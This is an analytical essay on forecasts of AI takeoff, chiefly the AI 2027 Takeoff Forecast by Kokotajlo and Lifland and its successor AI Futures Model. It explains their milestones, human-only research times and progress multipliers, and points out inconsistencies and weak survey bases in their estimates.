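# Estimating how fast AI will accelerate AI research: trend data and expert judgement in takeoff forecasts

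## What a takeoff forecast has to estimate

*Takeoff* is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A takeoff forecast estimates how long that period will last. AI research is cognitive work, so an AI that does part of it helps to build a better AI, which can do more of it. Progress may speed up as a result, but the speedup may be small because good ideas get harder to find and experiments still need chips.

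The best-known estimate comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. It gives a median takeoff time of about one year, measured from when AI outperforms the best human coders. The 80% range runs from three months to more than seventy years, so the median is much less certain than it sounds when quoted alone.

### Computing power and software

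AI developers make progress by using more computing power ("compute") or by improving the software, which here means the algorithms and data that turn compute into capability. *Effective compute* combines the two by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company triples the compute in its largest training run, and in the same year finds methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows ninefold. The measured efficiency gain depends on which test is chosen to judge whether the results are the same. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a recent growth rate of roughly tenfold a year and assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software.

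Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because the feedback is faster there. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost immediately, but a better chip design helps little until factories have mass-produced it, which takes years. So they ask how far AI could improve if training compute stopped growing on the day takeoff began. This assumption is conservative in one respect, since companies would presumably keep buying chips.

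Compute can still limit progress when a forecast holds it fixed. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, so a thousand tireless programmers sharing an unchanged supply of chips would spend much of their time waiting. How much this would slow research is one of the main disagreements in the field.

### The milestones

Forecasters divide takeoff into stages because AI is unlikely to match human researchers at everything at the same time. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide software research into selecting experiments and implementing them (writing the code, running it and watching for faults). Skill at selection is called *research taste*, and it includes choosing research directions and learning from experimental results. They expect AI to master implementation first, and order the milestones accordingly, because code is plentiful as training data and it is easier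 to check whether a program works than whether a research idea was good.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and in many copies | On 5% of its compute, a company can run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its top coder |
| Automated coder (AC) | All of a leading company's coding | The company would sooner give up its human software engineers than its coding AI |
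| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | Coding and research taste both reach the level of the best humans |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, far better than any human | Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
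| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, far better than the best humans | Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

SC and SAR come from Kokotajlo and Lifland. AC and TED-AI come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor built by the same forecasters and their colleagues. AC is the weaker of the two coding milestones. An AC only has to be worth more to the company than its human coders, a test that the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as a choice between laying off every software engineer and switching off the AI. An SC must also be thirty times as fast as the best coder. A forecast of AC in 2028 may therefore be fully consistent with a forecast of SC in 2029.

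The definition of SAR also changed between the two models. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland required a SAR to be 30 times faster than the best researcher and 30 times as numerous as the company's staff. In the later model, a SAR only has to meet the requirements for an AC and match the research taste of a human staff whose members are all as good as its best one.

A SIAR's lead over the best researcher must be twice the best researcher's lead over the median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure these leads in doublings of the value of someone's work. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, that lead is two doublings. A SIAR must then be four doublings ahead of the best researcher, so its work must be worth sixteen times as much. The AI Futures Project measures the same gap in standard deviations. The model is less reliable for TED-AI and ASI because it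 tracks skill at AI research, and its authors call the translation into general ability very rough.

### Dividing human time by a multiplier

Imagine that a company has just built a superhuman coder and may not use it. The number of researchers stays fixed, the stock of chips stays fixed, and no training run may use more compute than the one that produced the SC. The years this company would need to reach the next milestone are the *human-only time*. Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If five weeks of work without AI would bring as much algorithmic progress as one week with it, the multiplier is 5. The basic sum is short:

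calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier

A gap of ten human-only years takes two years at a constant multiplier of 5, but the multiplier rises along the way because the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate the multiplier at the start and end of the gap and use a simulation to raise it in between. With their median estimates, this shortens the 19 human-only years between SAR and SIAR to about four months.

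A shortage of compute for experiments lowers the multiplier. The gradual exhaustion of easy ideas lengthens the human-only time but does not also lower the multiplier, because that would count it twice. Neither quantity can be fully measured directly, since no leading company will spend a decade doing research without AI to measure its progress.

### Three speedups that people confuse

A statement such as "AI has made research three times faster" can refer to at least three quantities that differ greatly in size.

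*Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers and engineers get their own work done with AI. An engineer who finishes in a day what used to take four has a labour uplift of 4. *Coding uplift* is the same measure for coding alone, and the two can easily differ. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

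The progress multiplier measures how much faster a laboratory's algorithms improve with AI than they would without it. A laboratory has a multiplier of 3 if its algorithms improve in ten weeks as much as they would have in thirty without AI. The multiplier is normally smaller than the labour uplift, because people who work faster still wait for experiments. The AI Futures Project now calls the same quantity "AI software R&D uplift", which is easily confused with labour uplift.

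*Overall acceleration* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at their historical rate, counting both software and compute. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. Doubling the overall rate is a much bigger change than doubling labour, because software is only one input to capabilities and labour is only one input to software. Cotra reckons that a twofold overall acceleration may need a labour uplift of about 10. Unlike the other two measures, overall acceleration includes faster progress from any cause, so an analyst still has to work out how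 much of the change AI brought about.

### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters have three places to get their figures: trends that they extrapolate, experts whom they ask, and their own judgement.

The most important trend in this literature is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and then had AI models attempt the same ones. OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that took people around 110 minutes, and the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To get a date by extending this trend, a forecaster must decide what horizon amounts to an automated coder (AC), which the data don't determine. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the requirement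 from three-year tasks to one-year tasks (at 80% success) because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. It bends upwards if each doubling comes more easily than the last, and according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that governs this bend in the AI Futures Model can move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049.

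Surveys can give inconsistent answers to similar questions. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116, even though those sound like nearly the same event. Surveys about takeoff itself also have tiny samples. One of the surveys behind *AI 2027* had eight respondents, who were current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees and friends of the authors.

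Much of a takeoff forecast rests on judgement. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to their forecast saying that it relied substantially on intuition, and that they saw no way round this because the evidence was too thin to extrapolate conclusively. They have a point, because takeoff runs through a range of ability that no one has observed. Trends have to be extended well past their last data point, and experts asked about working beside thousands of superhuman researchers have to imagine it, much as the forecaster does. It therefore matters a good deal whether a given number comes from measurement or judgement. New data could show within a year that a measured doubling time is wrong, but a guess about the multiplier from a superintelligent researcher can't be tested until such a researcher exists.

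### Reading the ranges

The forecasts are probability distributions. The *median* is the value that the forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. The forecaster gives an 80% chance that the true value lies within the *80% interval*, a 10% chance that it is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. These probabilities are degrees of belief, because there are no past takeoffs from which to calculate frequencies.

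Many of the inputs are *lognormal*, which means that their uncertainty is symmetrical in ratios. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median of five years for the human-only time between an AI as good as a median researcher and a SAR, with an 80% interval from one year (five divided by five) to 25 years (five times five). A lognormal distribution suits a quantity that cannot be negative and might well be several times larger than expected, and it has a long upper tail.

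Forecasters combine such inputs using *Monte Carlo* simulation. A computer picks one value at random from each distribution, calculates the resulting dates, and repeats this many times. The spread of those dates is the forecast, and it reflects only the uncertainty that the forecasters entered. Kokotajlo and Lifland, short of time, used a single value for each progress multiplier, so their published ranges leave out their uncertainty about the multipliers, which were among the things they were least sure of.

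### The main models

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts takeoff at a much earlier point than later work does. The report defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson first guesses how much compute would be enough to train such an AI with 2020 methods, then models how investment, hardware research and software research change as automation feeds back into each. The median takeoff in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is 3.6 years. This does not conflict with the one-year median in *AI 2027*, because Davidson's period ends roughly when full automation of research begins, and most of the *AI 2027* takeoff comes after that point.

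The *AI 2027* forecast of April 2025 assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. For each gap from there to ASI, it divides the time humans alone would need by a multiplier, which gives a median ASI date of April 2028. It holds compute fixed throughout.

The AI Futures Model (December 2025, revised during 2026) covers the whole path from the present to ASI in one set of equations and lets compute grow. The original version relies on the time horizon trend up to the automated coder. After that, the outcome depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Lifland's settings give a 38% probability of a takeoff at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median. Kokotajlo wrote at the model's release that he trusted it less on takeoff than on the date of coding automation, and that arguments about how to model takeoff at all mattered more for now than evidence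 about any single parameter.

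## Estimating how long human researchers alone would need

The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast covers three gaps: from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and from the SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Kokotajlo and Lifland think that human researchers working without the new AI would need about 4, 19 and 95 years, respectively, to cross them. The three estimates are not independent, because the 19 and the 95 come from formulas whose main input is a guess closely tied to the 4, so a reason to doubt that guess is a reason to doubt all three.

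### The rules of the thought experiment

OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*, has just finished an SC in March 2027, and its researchers must now build a SAR without using the SC. Their staff, chips and training compute are fixed at the levels already described, except for about 1% extra compute to try out new algorithms.

Kokotajlo and Lifland set the staff size by extending OpenBrain's hiring trend to March 2027 as if AI had replaced nobody. Otherwise the estimate would depend on staffing decisions, because a company that had already dismissed most of its researchers would need much longer to make the same progress without AI.

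The researchers may train on AI-generated data or run experiments on the AI itself, but they may not let it choose experiments, write the code or improve the training process. The comparison rules out help from any AI newer than 2024, not just the SC, so OpenBrain's staff would have to go back to that year's coding assistants.

A human-only year therefore differs from a year of recent history. Research staffs and chip stocks grew quickly over the past decade, so each year contained more research than the one before. In the thought experiment, every year contains the same amount, and the researchers use up the easy ideas as they go. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust for this by intuition for the gap between SC and SAR, and with a formula for the later gaps.

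### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

An SC implements experiments better than any human, but it may choose them badly. How long this takes to fix depends on what the SC lacks, and Kokotajlo and Lifland weigh four possibilities.

| What separates the SC from a SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that need no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
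| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The 15% chance of no gap reflects how badly people have judged which skills would be hard for machines. In the best-known example, Moravec's paradox, machines mastered chess before walking, even though people find walking easier. AI might gain research taste along with coding skill if training in one improves the other. Or perhaps great engineers and great scientists plan and notice dead ends in much the same way, and differ only in what they know. Both possibilities are plausible, but neither comes with evidence about how likely it is.

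The next two rows, which together account for 55%, cover an SC whose training never taught it the missing skills. Developers train AI agents in *environments*, collections of tasks with a way of scoring the results. A new environment might put the AI in charge of a team of SCs and ask it to replicate a paper, or ask it to predict the result of an experiment before it runs. Another task could ask an AI whose training data ends six months ago to name the most promising breakthroughs since then.

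Those tasks have answers to check against, but many research judgements don't. The only way to find out whether a two-year research plan is any good may be to spend two years on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that coding has a similar problem. No automatic test shows whether a program faithfully carries out a scientist's intentions, but OpenBrain has by assumption built an SC anyway. Whatever method overcame that obstacle may, with some tinkering, work for research judgements too. If it doesn't, they count the obstacle as a scientific one.

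If the new environments are no more expensive to train in than the old ones, engineers only have to design, build and test them, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would take one to four years. They raise the estimate to about five years if training is expensive, for instance because large teams of agents work in the environments on long research projects. In that case, OpenBrain has to wait until better algorithms make the training affordable, because it can't buy more chips.

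This estimate cannot be checked against the trend in algorithmic progress, because Kokotajlo and Lifland do not say how much extra compute they have in mind. On Forethought's figures for recent growth, better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Five years at that rate would reduce the compute needed for the training some 300-fold, though a company with a fixed staff and fixed chips would probably manage less.

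### The scientific case and its one historical example

The last 30% covers gaps that better environments would not close. Scientists can learn a lot from a handful of experiments, whereas current training methods need far more examples. This *data efficiency* may matter less for programming than for research. The methods that produced the SC may also work only where someone can check the answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that humans would need years, but not decades, to overcome such a limit.

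They give two reasons. One is that the forecast already assumes an SC in March 2027, and most barriers deep enough to block a SAR would have blocked the SC as well. This is reasonable for barriers in general but weakest for their own examples. They picked data efficiency because research may need it and coding may not.

The other reason is the speed of past progress. Their example is that game-playing AI went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero "in about a decade", but it took about six years. AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the program the following January. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero in November 2021. Even *EfficientZero V2* (2024) came a little over eight years after the AlphaGo paper.

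The correct dates fit the five-year estimate better than the wrong ones. The example is also apt because the advance was in data efficiency. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, played 21 million games in training, and Ye and colleagues calculate that a professional would need 11,500 years to play that many. EfficientZero reached a median score of 109% of human performance on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play.

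Still, this is thin support for a number that has 30% of the weight. Atari games and Go are different problems, so the two programs don't mark the beginning and end of work on a single one. The field also gained researchers and chips every year, which OpenBrain would not, so six calendar years probably correspond to a longer human-only time. And Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a barrier that researchers had already overcome. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo names data efficiency as one of two limitations of current AI that still seem especially plausible to him. He writes that he would not be very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, though he also thinks the rest might take only a few years.

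Guesses of this kind can also overestimate the time needed. According to Silver and colleagues, people had thought a victory like AlphaGo's was at least a decade away.

### Adding up the four cases

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the table as a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10. Mixing the three nonzero cases in proportion to their probabilities gives a median a little under 4 years and an interval of roughly 1.4 to 12, so the summary is fair, though it trims the upper end. Including the 15% chance of zero lowers the overall median to a little over 3 years.

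Later in the same document, however, they give this estimate a 90th percentile of 20 years, while their summary gives 10. Under the summary's distribution, the chance of needing more than 20 years is below 2%, and none of the four cases has a 90th percentile above 15 years. The 20-year figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The discrepancy matters mainly because it may also affect the next gap, since they mention the 20 years while working out the input for that one.

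### From SAR to SIAR

By definition, a SIAR's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate how long humans would need to get from an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher to a SAR, and then scale that time up. This avoids guessing directly how long it would take to build something as far beyond human ability as a SIAR.

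Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this smaller step would take 5 years, with an 80% interval from 1 to 25. They start with the 4 years between SC and SAR and add a little time at the front. They expect the first SC to have research taste around the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff, though its coding would partly make up for this. An AI as useful as the median researcher should therefore appear perhaps zero to three months before the SC. They convert this into zero to three human-only years, using their estimate that an SC makes software progress five times faster. Three months at that speed equals only fifteen months of human work, not three years, but the error has little effect on the median, which rises by only one year.

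The scaling depends on two assumptions. The first is that the value of researchers' work within OpenBrain follows a lognormal distribution, so the gaps between them can sensibly be measured as ratios. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that this fails below the median, because companies don't hire people below a certain standard, but they ignore the problem for lack of time. The second is that every doubling of the total research effort so far multiplies the value of the AI's work by the same factor. Davidson's 2023 model makes a very similar assumption. Together, the two assumptions imply that closing a gap of twice as many doublings in value takes twice as many doublings of effort.

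To count those doublings, one has to know how much research had already gone into AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the total at about 10 years when the median-level AI arrives, counted in years of research at the 2025 level. If humans need 5 more years to reach a SAR, the total grows from 10 to 15, which is a factor of 1.5. A gap twice as large requires the same factor twice over, or 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The total must therefore rise from 15 to 33.75:

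SAR to SIAR = 15 × (15/10)² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If ideas did not get harder to find, a gap twice as large would take twice as long, or 10 years. Diminishing returns add the other 9 years, and they add far more if the smaller step is harder than expected. If that step takes humans 10 years instead of 5, the total effort doubles from 10 to 20. It then has to double twice more, to 80, so the gap takes 60 years.

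The result also depends on the total of 10 years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a quick estimate and hold fixed in their simulation. If the true total were 5 years, the gap would take 30 years, and if it were 20, the gap would take 14. The result is less sensitive to this total than to the 5-year step, but the published interval leaves out the uncertainty in the total.

That interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Its ends follow almost directly from the range for the smaller step, since the formula converts 1 year to 2.3 and 25 years to about 390. An upper end of 25 years makes sense if the time from SC to SAR has a 90th percentile of 20 years. If the 90th percentile is 10, as in the summary, adding the full three years at the front gives 13, which the formula converts to about 100. The upper end of the published range for SIAR could therefore be nearly four times too high because of the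 inconsistency in the step before it.

The same guesses also imply a value for r, the returns to research, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. The formula above doesn't need r because it only compares one gap with another, but r largely determines whether progress speeds up once AI does all the research. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland worked backwards to r by matching the growth from 10 to 15 years of effort, about 0.6 doublings, to a roughly fivefold gain in research speed suggested by a small survey. This gave an r of about 4. If the step had been 10 years instead of 5, r would have been about 2.3.

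In December 2025 the AI Futures Project called this procedure a crude estimate and reported that the model had in fact used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. An r derived from a guess about human-only time can't independently support that guess, but one measured from past gains in algorithmic efficiency could.

### From SIAR to ASI

A SIAR is far better than any human at AI research, but an ASI has to be far better than any human at virtually every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance from SIAR to ASI in jumps, where one jump is the distance from SAR to SIAR.

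Slightly less than one jump comes from a change in the baseline. The definition of SIAR compares the best researcher with the median one at OpenBrain, but the definition of ASI uses the median professional in the whole field. They guess that this person is only a little better than OpenBrain's worst researcher, so the human lead that the ASI must double is much larger. They add only half a jump for extending the AI's superiority from AI research to everything else, because they expect much of the skill to transfer, particularly if developers train the AI in environments designed to teach general abilities. The sum is 1.25 jumps, which they raise to 1.5 to allow for changing returns to research. Their 80% interval is 0.3 to 7.5 jumps.

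One jump multiplied total effort by 2.25, from 15 years to 33.75, so one and a half jumps would multiply it by about 3.4, to 114 years. Humans would therefore need another 80 years. The simulation, which draws inputs from their whole ranges instead of using the central values, gives a median of 95 years and an 80% interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

Readers need not take the million years literally. The figure is so large because the number of jumps is an exponent, which turns ordinary uncertainty about it into enormous uncertainty about time. If the step from median researcher to SAR takes 25 years and the last gap is about three jumps, both within the stated ranges, the formula gives a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their 90th percentile is probably too high. They add that software progress could conceivably slow dramatically before ASI if training compute never grew, so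 the upper end can be read as meaning that a company might never reach ASI without more chips.

The ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 400,000, so the median of 95 years tells us very little by itself. A median of 30 or 300 years would have been equally defensible with the same range. On these assumptions, ASI may be a short step beyond a SIAR or practically out of reach on fixed hardware, and the model includes no evidence that favors either possibility. That is why the forecast's dates for ASI extend past 2100 even though its median is 2028.

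### How one guess determines the rest

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the size of the step from median researcher to SAR to calculate both later gaps. The table below applies their formulas to different sizes of that step, with all other inputs at their central estimates.

| Median researcher to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 2 years | 5.3 years | 13 years |
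| 5 years (their median) | 19 years | 80 years |
| 10 years | 60 years | 560 years |
| 25 years | 390 years | 18,000 years |

Doubling the guess from 5 to 10 years triples the time from SAR to SIAR and multiplies the time from SIAR to ASI by seven, because the formulas compound. If total effort has grown by some factor by the time a SAR arrives, it has grown by the cube of that factor when the SIAR arrives and by the sixth power when ASI does.

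The simulation also links the first gap to the later ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland set a correlation of 0.8 between the SC-to-SAR time and the median-to-SAR time, so a run with a slow first gap will usually have slow later ones. This is sensible, because if research taste is hard to acquire at the human level, it's probably hard to acquire beyond it. But it means that errors don't cancel out across the three gaps as they would if the estimates were independent. If the four cases at the start are too optimistic, every later stage is too fast, by a growing margin.

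### What other forecasters expected

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked for estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the *AI 2027* forecast of when an SC would arrive. Its four forecasters on the project were Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge, and their estimates appear beside the main ones in Kokotajlo and Lifland's document.

Only one of those numbers is a human-only time. Three of the forecasters gave an average of 11.5 years for the gap from SAR to SIAR, with a range of 1.75 to 27, while Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 19 years, with a range of 2.3 to 380. The central estimates are fairly close, given how uncertain the subject is, but the upper ends are far apart. The FutureSearch forecasters evidently expected less severe diminishing returns than the formula's worst cases assume.

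FutureSearch's published figure for the gap from SC to SAR is calendar time with AI helping, so it is not comparable to the 4 human-only years. The four forecasters averaged 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

FutureSearch's forecasters also estimated the calendar time from SAR to SIAR. They expected it to take about a year, roughly three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, although they thought humans alone would need less time. They must therefore have expected much less help from AI, so the two groups disagree mostly about the multiplier. This agrees with FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), which gives slow experiments as a main reason to expect slower progress. Some experiments take weeks or months to produce a result, and researchers need the result before they know what to try next.

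The agreement on human-only time is weak confirmation at best. It comes from three or four people who also relied on judgement and had worked with Kokotajlo and Lifland on a companion forecast. Their estimates also assumed a world in which a SAR exists in 2027, which FutureSearch considered unlikely. Schwarz reports in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that the FutureSearch team's median for the SC alone was 2033.

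Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimates are conditional in the same way, since they assume an SC in March 2027. Lifland explains why the date matters in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. If coding automation comes early, it evidently took less compute and algorithmic progress than many people expected, and later steps will probably take less as well. An SC in the 2030s would therefore be a reason to raise the human-only times of 4, 19 and 95 years.

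### What the estimates rest on

The table lists the inputs by where they come from.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four cases | 15%, 25%, 30%, 30% | Intuition |
| Time to build new environments | 2 years, or 5 if they need more compute | Intuition |
| Time for a scientific advance | 5 years | Intuition, with one historical example |
| Median researcher to SC | 0 to 3 years | Intuition |
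| Median researcher to SAR | 5 years (1 to 25) | Intuition, built on the rows above |
| Research effort before the median-level AI | 10 years | Rough extrapolation of past research effort |
| Equal gain from every doubling of effort | Assumed | Intuition, with a precedent in Davidson's model |
| Jumps from SIAR to ASI | 1.5 (0.3 to 7.5) | Intuition |

Only the 10 years of past research come from anything like a trend, and none of the human-only times come from a survey of AI researchers. The estimates of how much AI would speed up the work, by contrast, rely heavily on surveys. In the AXRP interview, Lifland also calls the human-only years the rougher half of the calculation. He recalls that Kokotajlo had some ideas about the early steps, which Lifland then extrapolated roughly to the later milestones. He thinks the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask anyone about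 human-only time.

Lifland had tried another approach in early 2024, a model with an explicit pool of possible experiments, each with its own value and running time. He and Kokotajlo thought it was promising but did not find time to develop it.

Their general defence, given in the December 2025 disclaimer, is that there is too little evidence to forecast takeoff without intuition. In a fuller defence that month, the AI Futures Project argued that any serious forecaster has to weigh arguments that no dataset can settle, and that these judgements improve as the forecaster learns more facts and considers more arguments. A model with guessed inputs also lets critics see and replace each guess.

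No purely empirical forecast was available, so it was reasonable to use judgement. But thin evidence doesn't explain why the 90th percentile for the same quantity is 10 years in one place and 20 in another, and a disclaimer in April would have been more useful to readers than one in December. The AI Futures Project's own best guess is that extrapolating quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. By that standard, the estimates of human-only time were the part of the forecast that most needed replacing.

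The successor model of December 2025 no longer uses estimates of how long humans would take to cross each gap. One of its main inputs is instead how quickly AI's research taste improves, which the forecasters estimate from how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields. They still use surveys to estimate how wide that range is among AI researchers, and Lifland told AXRP that both estimates remain very uncertain.

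## Estimating how much AI would speed up the research

To turn the human-only times into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland need to estimate how much AI would speed up the research. By their multipliers, progress that would take humans alone a year would take about two weeks with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and between four and five hours with artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | How they reached it |
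|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 | Five guessed factors that multiply to 5.8 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | Two estimates that use surveys, 26 and 24, and a third of 417 that they set aside |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | The SAR's 25 times 10, from a survey of eight people |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | The SIAR's 250 times 8, extrapolated from the same survey |

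The speedup estimates rely more on surveys than the estimates of human-only research time do, but the survey samples are tiny, and the speedup estimate for the SC doesn't use a survey.

### The superhuman coder

An SC is 30 times faster than the best human coder and works in many copies, so Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding overall would go about 100 times faster. Research would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an SC to help little with any of this. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* also thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most of the gain from an SC must therefore come from using plentiful code to get more out of the chips.

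| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest factor comes from concentrating compute on one team at a time. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote the code for its next experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a team given all the compute instead of a fifth would work only about 1.5 times as fast. If writing code took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished, and would work about five times as fast. The company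 could then put all its chips on whatever mattered most that week.

Together the five factors give a multiplier of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. That interval treats the five guesses as independent, so that an overestimate in one tends to cancel an underestimate in another. But the same people made all five guesses with the same picture of research in mind, so their errors could run in the same direction. The multiplier would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

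They settle on 5 after weighing some things they left out. An SC would help a little with choosing experiments and could build better training environments, which points to a higher number. But there may also be bottlenecks they haven't thought of, and the same method gives an implausibly high number for the SAR, which both point to a lower number.

### Three estimates for the superhuman researcher

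Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the implausible multiplier of 417 for the SAR by starting with the SC's multiplier of 5 and applying seven more factors. The largest is better research taste from putting more thought into every decision, which they put at 2 to 8 times. Better taste from having more able researchers contributes another 1.5 to 5 times, while shared blind spots multiply the total by 0.3 to 1. The result has a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. The only reason they give for setting it aside is that it "feels too high".

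They were probably right, because multiplying many factors compounds small errors in each. If each of the seven were 50% too high, the product would be 17 times too high, which is about the ratio of 417 to 25. The factors also overlap. A company that stops hopeless experiments early has less to gain from running smaller experiments, and concentrating compute on the best project appears in both the SC's list and the SAR's.

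But the same doubt then applies to the SC's multiplier. The seven extra factors multiplied the SC's 5 by 83, and Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted only a fivefold increase, which is a little over a third as many doublings. Applying the same discount to the SC's 5.8 would leave a multiplier of about 2. This discount may be too harsh, because the SC's list is shorter and its ranges are narrower, but nothing in the forecast shows that 5 is a better estimate than 2 or 3.

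The other two estimates for the SAR draw on four small surveys.

| Who answered | What they were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 185 people on Twitter | How much faster their research would go with ten times the compute | Median between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end |
| Six AI safety researchers on Slack | The same, and how fast it would go with a tenth of the compute | Medians of 1.18 times and 0.6 times |
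| Eight friends of the forecasters, current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff | How much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best, compared with everyone being as good as its median | Median of 6.25 times, or 3.25 for research taste alone |
| Five current or former employees of leading AI companies | How fast AI would progress with 30 copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast | 1.5 to 20 times |

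The estimate of 26 starts from the company's existing staff and changes one thing at a time. The first change is that everyone works 30 times as fast. The chips don't speed up, so each person has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of working time. The median Slack respondent thought that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their normal speed. (There were six answers, but they seem to come from five people, one of whom gave separate figures for theoretical and experimental work.) Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the 60% to 40%, because research at the leading companies depends more on compute. They then extrapolate from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, get 22%, and multiply by 30 to reach a speedup of about 7. Their formula gives 26%, so the speedup should be nearer 8.

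That mistake affects the speedup much less than the choice of 40% does. Keeping the respondents' 60% would have given a speedup of 14, and using the lowest answer in the poll, 20%, would have given 3.

Next they add 30 times as many researchers, which they estimate by brainstorming would triple progress. Then everyone becomes as good as the best. A real company already employs some of its best people, so they count half the gain that their eight friends reported, measured in doublings, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. Last, they allow for AI copies having less varied ideas than a human staff, a penalty they "wildly guess" and which roughly halves the total:

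7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

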